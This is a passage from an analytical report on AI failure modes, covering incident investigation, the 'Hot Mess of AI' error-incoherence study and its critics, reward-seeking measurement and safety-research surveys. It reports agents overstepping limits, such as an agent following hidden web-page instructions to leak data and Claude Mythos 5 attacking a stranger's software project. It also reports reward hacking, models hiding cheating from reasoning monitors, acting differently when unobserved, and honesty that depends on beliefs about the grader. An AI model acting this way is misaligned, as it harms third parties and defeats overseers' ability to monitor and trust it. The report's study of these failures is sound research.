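Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate these cases, based partly on how aviation traces an accident back through several layers of causes. They distinguish three kinds:

- **System factors** are choices made in development, such as the training data, the reward, the standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
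- **Contextual factors** are the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent finds.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

One incident can involve all three. If a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent follows them and sends out private data, the page is a contextual factor, poor screening of inputs is a system factor, and the agent's failure to recognise the trick is a cognitive error.

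Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools, and to give investigators access to the system itself. Applied to the explanations for overstepping, their proposal suggests the following tests:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | A tool failed, or the agent's action served no part of the task | Activity log and tool records |
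| Misreading | The agent stops in reruns that state the facts plainly | Activity log and access to the same model |
| Omitted limit | The agent stops in reruns that state the limit | Every instruction the agent received, and access to the same model |
| Finishing at any cost | The agent continues after learning both the facts and the limit | All of these, plus training records |

Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), because reporting is voluntary. Anyone who classifies the MJ Rathbun case from news reports can read the attack the agent published but not the agent's log.

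A model's chain of thought is useful but unreliable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which an agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat on a coding test. When researchers penalised such reasoning in training, models could learn to hide the behaviour. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also ran a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the logs of its incidents. The monitor missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Investigators therefore need the reruns as well as the log.

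Training records are the hardest to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model complete its task. Anthropic, which has the records, found biased reasoning in logs from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts. But the bias did not become more common during training, which counts against the simplest form of that theory. Adding more exercises in aligned behaviour reduced the bias. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

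## Measuring whether a model's errors are random or consistent

Rerunning an agent helped researchers explain individual incidents, and repeating a task many times can also show whether a model fails the same way each time. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep reaching the same wrong outcome, while one that blunders should reach different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) based a set of experiments on this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

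The title refers to a hypothesis that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. It holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become more of a "hot mess", meaning that it is harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein considers harms like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than a takeover by one misaligned AI. If he is right, the critics' point applies to future systems as well as present ones.

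### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Write the correct answer as a list y, with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others, and write each of the model's answers as a similar list f. The average of all its answers is f̄. To get the error of one attempt, take the difference between y and f for each option, square it, and add up the results. The difference has two parts:

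y − f = (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Squaring this and averaging over all attempts gives one term for each part, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because the attempts' differences from their own average cancel out. That leaves

average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f̄ − f|²

or, in words, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

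error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that comes from variation in its answers. The share ranges from 0, when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when all the error comes from variation. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Suppose two models each choose the correct answer to a question, option A, 4 times in 10. The consistent model chooses B whenever it is wrong, and the scattered model divides its wrong answers evenly among B, C and D.

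| | Consistent model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (A, B, C, D) | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Bias² | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Total error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.4 | 0.6 |

These models would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test, but they need different repairs. If a user asks a question many times and takes the most common answer, that answer will almost always be right for the scattered model and almost always be the wrong answer, B, for the consistent one.

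Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to a model they retrain several times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and ask it each question repeatedly, so the variation comes from randomness in the model's text generation and from changes to the examples in its prompt. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the formula, and the squared-error version gave the same overall pattern.

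### The experiments

The team ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on three leading reasoning models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of size, they used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They collected at least 30 samples per question, because the overall estimates settled after around 30 samples in a check with 100 samples from o3-mini.

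| Test | What the model does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | The right option |
| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions | The right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 real software problems, using tools | Passing each of the project's automatic tests |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about, for example, being switched off | The answer labelled as safe |

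They also trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. This gave them a simple example of a system trained to pursue one goal, with no ambiguity about what it should do.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasons, or the more actions it takes, the more its errors come from variance. In the summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they call this their most robust finding. When they sorted questions by a model's average reasoning length, error-incoherence rose with length for every leading model and task they tested. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones made fewer errors. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence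 started lowest but rose most steeply.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the team split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that gap. A long argument could make a plausible case for any of the options, while a short one may support only one or two. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models work, but the correlation still holds and is useful to someone who only wants to know when to expect erratic answers.

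Another result suggests that when a model reasons for unusually long without being told to, the length is more a sign that it is struggling than a cause of incoherent errors. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it.

A hard question could lead a model to the same tempting wrong answer every time, and the experiments show that this happens less than one might expect. One reader commented that the main finding is trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are random, but this overlooks that mistakes can be consistent.

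### Larger models and repeated attempts

The effect of model size is much less clear. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones and became the main limit on accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same general pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

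In the bowl experiment, as models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The team concludes that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

The paper also includes a 2023 survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five ranked these by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by how well a consistent set of goals could explain their behaviour. Participants judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. These are impressions from a very small group, and an institution can seem incoherent because it has many legitimate goals.

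Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, lowered error-incoherence as theory predicts. The team took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. With groups of ten, the scattered model in the example above would have a variance of 0.072 instead of 0.72, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.13. Ensembling suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has deleted a database usually can't undo the deletion and average over several attempts.

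### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. The link between bias and misalignment is weak, because a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time without having any goal that favours that answer. For example, if most of a model's training text repeats a popular misconception, the model will make that error very consistently, and better data will fix it.

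Conventional software makes the problem more obvious. A program like MIDAS would presumably reach the same conclusion each time it processed the same file, so its error-incoherence would be 0. The health score's would be too, because it is a fixed formula. The measure cannot distinguish the report's clearest malfunction from its clearest wrong objective. Scattered errors can come from either kind of failure as well:

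| | Errors mostly consistent | Errors mostly scattered |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | MIDAS misreading the same bad record | DeepSeek-V3 miscounting the Ds in a word as 2 or 3 |
| **Wrong objective** | The health score ranking patients by cost | A chatbot guessing birthdays because tests reward guesses |

Hägele and colleagues partly address this by dividing bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the one its designers intended. Goal misgeneralisation and simple ignorance would both contribute to the first gap. The health score's error belongs to the second.

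The researchers believe that their own tasks had no meaningful gap between the training objective and what people want, since everyone wants the right answer on a science test. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how often badly chosen objectives cause harm. When the objective is poor, the researchers expect this gap, the second part of the bias, to dominate as models improve, because variance and the first part would both shrink towards zero. They therefore conclude that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important. Critics of alignment research can cite the paper against the fear that a model will spontaneously develop a goal nobody trained into it, but not against work on wrong objectives in general.

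The measure also makes rare harmful behaviour look random, even when it always takes the same form. If all of a model's wrong answers to a question are identical, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy, as with the consistent model above. A model that behaves well in nine runs out of ten and takes the same forbidden shortcut in the tenth would therefore score 0.9, close to the score for purely random errors.

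A model's error-incoherence score depends heavily on where the reruns begin. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs of the UK hacking exercise, which gives a score of 0.79 if we count each run as either overstepping or not. When researchers restarted it just before its worst attack, it continued the attack in every trial, which would score 0.

This arithmetic doesn't undermine the finding about long reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, and lower accuracy alone would have reduced error-incoherence.

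### Critics and replies

The best-known criticism is RobertM's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objects that the paper gives a narrow statistical measure the name of a much broader quality. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition, but it would hardly ever make a mistake. RobertM sees no reason to find such a model reassuring.

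Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position. If the model did pursue a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less organised. This is plausible for errors that really are random, but less reassuring for an agent that needs only one successful run to do serious damage.

In another reply, a member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The team later revised the blog post, for which Sohl-Dickstein apologised. The current paper uses "error-incoherence", but the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the older term.

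RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. As Gemma 3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. In a reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein counts two of three experimental settings as showing a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two are the survey of 15 people and the bowl experiment. The third, which tested actual language models, gave the mixed results. RobertM's argument is stronger here, though the data do fit Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent.

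The bowl experiment is also weak evidence about goals. RobertM points out that the small models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they tended towards something else. Every example in their training data pointed to the correct target, so they had no other goal to learn. An experiment on goal misgeneralisation would need training data that fits two goals equally well, as the coin-collecting agent's did.

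The sharpest disagreement is about deception. RobertM complains that the paper practically assumes away the possibility that a model hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model easily fits the framework as a case of high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true once the model acts on its aims, but during testing it would give the answers its developers hope for. RobertM notes that its remaining errors could then look scattered and innocent.

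A commenter on RobertM's post makes a reasonable counterargument, that a highly capable planner with the wrong objective would know which action served that objective best and so would have little reason to vary its behaviour. Frequent scattered errors are therefore some evidence against that kind of failure. The commenter also thinks a well-calibrated version of the paper would have called its results "extremely weak evidence" that advanced AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, particularly since the models tested are now more than a year behind the best ones.

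*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but divides the inconsistent errors into three kinds. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and choose badly. The post proposes repeating the failed runs with the relevant instruction placed just before the decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would point to a problem with the model's values.

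The post predicts that lost instructions will be the most common cause of failure, but it reports no test of this. Its method would still be an improvement, because it tries to remove the cause instead of inferring it from how much the answers vary.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can also have a consistent aim that produces no errors on an ordinary test. During reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. The model might learn to do the task, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, which can come from a narrow habit, such as telling the computer to skip difficult tests, in a model with no notion of a grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

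An honest model and a reward-seeker act alike whenever the grader wants the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gave models false beliefs about what the grader wanted. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

1. They chose two ways of writing the same code in the language Python, the list comprehension and the for-loop. Neither is better in any moral sense, and a programmer has to pick one.
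2. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks indicating that the grader rewards comprehensions while another authority, such as the developer, prefers loops.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

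If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies cancels out any general tendency to use comprehensions. Setting the grader against another authority helps to rule out the innocent explanation that the model assumes its users want what the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow in later versions. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

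The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested the late version while it held that belief could get excellent results that wouldn't last once the belief changed.

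The researchers checked the grader gap on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, had a gap that changed far less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that it had taken up cheating less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to flatter.

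The evidence about how training changes models still comes mainly from one run at one company. During a training course, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

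These findings fit the hot mess results. Hägele and colleagues used tasks in which the rewarded answer was also the right one, so a reward-seeker would have tried to give the same answers as an honest model, and its errors on hard questions could be just as scattered. We can tell from scattered errors that a model can't reliably reach its target, but not why it was trying to reach it.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

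Recent work explains the spread of such tendencies with ideas from evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how the average level of a trait changes in a population:

change in average trait = selection + transmission

In reinforcement learning, selection depends on whether outputs with more of a trait also earn more reward. Transmission covers changes in the trait within the outputs themselves as the model changes. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked three features of its internal activity: one that initially accompanied correct answers, one that accompanied wrong answers, and one that was neutral. They adjusted only the network's later layers, so the earlier layers represented any given text the same way throughout training and only selection could change the features. A feature's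 initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it changed, but the size of the change varied.

A trait can spread this way without causing success, as long as it is more common in the attempts that succeed. For example, if a model thinks about its grader in many of its successful attempts, training can strengthen that habit even though nobody meant to reward it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a formal framework for measuring these pressures. The team tested the framework on different reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

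Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. If all of them use one type of task, a trick that works only on that type can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are divided evenly among 100 types, each such trick can be reinforced only ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still be reinforced by all 1,000 updates. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

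The argument depends on the habit carrying over from one task to another, but many desirable abilities carry over too. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and doesn't involve trying to satisfy a grader. A disposition to do what the user asked would also carry over. It earns as much reward as reward-seeking whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so varied training is most likely to produce reward-seekers when its graders often reward something else.

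## What threat models and safety research cover

Malfunctions outnumber wrong objectives by roughly three to one in the incident records. Whether safety research has the opposite balance depends on what counts as safety research. The narrowest definition of alignment deliberately excludes malfunction, but a kind of malfunction was the most common subject among the papers in one broad review of AI safety.

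### The five problems of 2016

Researchers often cite the list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The list concerns accidents, which the paper defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that can arise when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other errors in implementing machine learning. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The last column below applies the definitions of malfunction and wrong objective used so far.

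| Problem | How the robot could go wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess so that it can no longer see it | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out a stray phone because nobody can check every item | Could be either |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a new technique and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Malfunction |
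| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in an office that are dangerous in a factory | Malfunction |

Scalable oversight is hard to classify. The designers know what they want, but it is impractical to check the robot's work often, so the robot has to extrapolate from a few examples. It might make a plain error or learn a goal that differs from the intended one.

So the list is split about evenly. Amodei and colleagues noted that researchers had already done considerable work on safe exploration and distributional shift, and less on wrong objectives, so in 2016 there was some reason to think that wrong objectives were the neglected subject. They added that people can discuss accidents productively without imagining a superintelligent machine.

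Although the list's definition of an accident includes implementation errors, none of its five problems is about them. The five problems also don't address whether the robot's task is possible, which is another instance of the functionality assumption.

### Testing the list on real failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems, found real cases that fitted each one, and looked for causes that the problem's definition left out.

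The examples chosen for safe exploration are two fatal crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after its software failed to tell the truck's white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so such errors were to be expected. The US National Transportation Safety Board therefore concentrated on the safeguards. It found that Tesla's system for using the steering wheel to check whether drivers were paying attention was not effective. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did.

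The side-effects case was a privacy lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed subscribers' records in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommendations. The 2016 paper describes designers who overlook a harm, but Raji and Dobbe point out that a company can also knowingly accept harm to other people, particularly if those people have little power to object.

The example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on medical guidelines and journals instead. When regulators approved a promising new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended without any doctor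 trusting the tool enough to use it on a patient. Watson is the clearest malfunction among these systems because it never did the job the hospital was paying for.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 vocabulary neglects mistakes in everyday engineering, such as building, integrating and maintaining a system. They also want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases instead of theory, and to consult people other than the developers about what counts as safe.

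Their conclusion complicates the charge against alignment research, though. They write that people "hardly ever" attribute such failures to a technological malfunction, and blame poor interactions among the system, its users and others affected. Yet the software in both cars failed at its task. The missing safeguards explain why those failures killed someone, so an investigator can reasonably blame the organisation while someone classifying the software's behaviour still records a malfunction.

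A handful of chosen cases can't show how often the 2016 list falls short. Raji and Dobbe also didn't test distributional shift, which is probably the best description of a car's failure to detect a white truck against the sky. Their evidence that the list neglects organisations is therefore stronger than their evidence that it neglects faulty software.

### Alignment without competence

Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 list, later proposed a much narrower subject. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was honestly trying to do what the person wanted. An assistant that fails to foresee a harmful side effect can also be aligned. Better knowledge would make either a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.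 On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment" and added that AI could go badly in other ways.

Christiano gives two reasons for leaving errors out of his definition of alignment. A broader definition would include much less urgent problems, and those problems probably need completely different techniques. The point about techniques is sound, since malfunctions and wrong objectives do need different repairs. The claim about urgency is weaker, because Christiano's own list of errors an aligned AI might make includes building an unaligned AI by accident. That would be a failure of competence, and it could be as serious as any problem the definition includes.

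The definition also excludes some failures that aren't malfunctions. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system, and warns against assuming that a system wants whatever its training optimised. The health score was trained to predict costs, but it wasn't trying to do anything in the ordinary sense, so its wrong objective is hard to describe as a failure of intent alignment. Intent alignment fits agents much better. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked a stranger's software project even though it could say, when asked, that doing so was out of scope.

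### Google DeepMind's reason for setting mistakes aside

Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves mistakes out as well, but it explains why at some length. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, prepare for AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They deal only with severe harm, by which they mean incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and they describe four areas of risk:

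- **Misuse:** a user gets the system to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
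- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm that no single change to one of them would have prevented.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. It excludes structural risks mainly because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues treat mistakes as out of scope because no adversary is trying to defeat the safeguards. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, where it has already made severe harm extremely unlikely. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them, and many people are already working on capability.

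They allow for two exceptions. An AI doing original research might invent something dangerous without recognising the danger, and military rivals might rush unreliable AI into situations with extreme stakes. To reduce the remaining risk, they suggest keeping AI out of such situations, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and introducing it in stages, as developers of self-driving cars do.

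This is a reason to leave mistakes out of a plan about severe harm, but it isn't evidence that anyone has ordinary mistakes under control. Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that other risks matter too. Their argument assumes that people will keep applying safety engineering to AI systems, and the MIDAS case shows that agencies don't always do so.

DeepMind's category of misalignment is also much wider than the word suggests. Under its plan, a system "knowingly" causes harm if the cause is something in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it could never put it into words. The plan's first example is software that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups. If a chatbot jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the plan counts that as a mistake, not misalignment.

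By this definition the health score was misaligned, because the badly chosen target was part of its training. Idaho's Medicaid formula was also misaligned, because the definition counts incorrect training data as a cause, although this report classifies the formula's failure as a malfunction. DeepMind's definition therefore covers some of the failures that critics accuse the field of ignoring, but the plan excludes them because they don't meet its high threshold for severity.

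### Frameworks that list malfunction

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists malfunctions as one of its main risk categories, alongside malicious use and systemic risks. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

The malfunction category has two parts. The first, "reliability challenges", covers invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues think misalignment makes this more likely, and they name goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as two causes of it. An AI that escaped its operators to pursue the wrong goal would therefore count as a malfunction in their terms, even if it did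 so competently.

They separate the two parts mainly by severity and capability. Unwanted behaviour by present systems belongs largely under reliability, while loss of control would require far more capable systems that use their abilities to undermine oversight. Mythos 5's attack fits neither part well, because the model was competent but nobody permanently lost control of it.

The report has 5 pages on reliability, 8 on loss of control and 26 on malicious use, though page counts are a crude measure of attention. Bengio and colleagues find weak evidence on both kinds of malfunction, reliability failures and loss of control. Tests of agent reliability are still few and unstandardised, and loss of control lacks detailed threat models. Some of the report's evidence is also out of date, because it comes from research published before December 2025, when agents consistently failed at longer tasks.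 They no longer do.

The report covers only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents, and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition discussed bias, but this one leaves it to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Neither MIDAS nor the health score would fall within the report's scope, although "malfunctions" appears in its table of contents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is closer to conventional engineering. It has one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for checking that the system works as specified. These headings nearly match the distinction between a wrong objective and a malfunction.

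| | Malfunction | Wrong objective | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei and colleagues** | Safe exploration and distributional shift | Side effects and reward hacking | No separate heading |
| **Christiano** | Outside alignment | Inside only if the AI isn't trying to do what its operator wants | Alignment is one way to prevent it |
| **Shah, Irpan and colleagues** | Mostly under mistakes, which they set aside | Misalignment | Misalignment, or structural risks if it happens gradually |
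| **Bengio and colleagues** | Reliability challenges | A cause of loss of control | Malfunctions, or partly systemic risks if it happens gradually |
| **Singapore AI Safety Institute** | Verification | Specification and validation | Risk assessment |

Comparing these frameworks by their headings would be misleading, because one classifies loss of control as a malfunction and another treats it as the opposite of a mistake.

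### What the published papers are about

The most direct evidence against the charge comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes of research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, which gave them 2,783 candidates, and kept 383 after reading them. They then sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

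1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification
4. lack of control enforcement
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour

Papers on noise and outliers deal with models that classify badly when their data is messy or mislabelled, an ordinary kind of malfunction. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains much of what critics associate with AI safety, including agents that tamper with their own rewards and the risk of human extinction. Some alignment work falls under "lack of control enforcement", which includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences. "System misspecification" is a broad category that includes misunderstood requirements, poor technical settings and models that take too long to retrain.

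In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argues that equating AI safety with preventing extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing brittle systems. The review finds many such engineers in the field, which supports this argument.

The search terms partly explain the result, since a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness. The sample was also mostly peer-reviewed, so it underrepresents alignment researchers, who often publish on forums, company websites and preprint servers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. But they also excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use, and so would have missed some research on malfunction, such as a study of why a particular benefits system failed. The review can't establish the balance of all safety research, but it does show that a large, established literature on malfunction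 exists.

Much of that literature tests algorithms on standard datasets or in simulations, and a method that copes with noisy images in a laboratory may not help a hospital whose software has stopped working. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for work on AI in actual use. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

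Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight areas where deployed AI could do harm. In the counts below, each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
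| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect the risks of deployed AI.

The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Safety and reliability as a whole make up only 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. The search was narrow. For accuracy, it used terms such as "hallucinations" and "factual error", so it would miss a paper about reliability that used other words.

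The companies look better on accuracy, the area closest to malfunction, than on most other areas. Accuracy accounts for about 1.6% of their papers, twice the universities' 0.8%. The behaviour row has six company papers, and reward hacking is only one of several topics it covers. This search therefore gives no sign that companies study wrong objectives in deployed products at the expense of errors, and both subjects are rare.

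The companies' most influential safety papers are about alignment and testing, with most of the testing done before a model's release. Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use, and got estimates of only 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. Their broad alignment category includes training with human feedback, which can make a model better at following instructions as well as less likely to cause harm, so the research in some of these papers probably reduces malfunctions too.

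They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, but counting papers can't establish anyone's motives. A simpler obstacle is that companies hold the logs that show how their products fail, so university researchers must rely on news reports and conversations that happen to become public.

Published safety papers also leave out much of the work that reduces malfunction. Product engineers fix errors without writing papers about them. If Shah, Irpan and colleagues are right that greater capability is a major remedy for mistakes, then much of the research that reduces malfunction is counted as capability research, not safety research. Neglect by the AI industry as a whole is therefore much harder to show than neglect by self-described alignment researchers. Paper counts also don't measure money or staff, and an expensive experiment may produce only one paper.

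### Alignment, AI safety and responsible AI

Whether the critics' charge is true depends on which sense of "alignment" they mean. It is true by definition of alignment in Christiano's sense, and the remaining dispute is about whether the excluded problems are less urgent. It is only partly true of alignment in DeepMind's sense, which includes biased loan software and badly chosen training targets.

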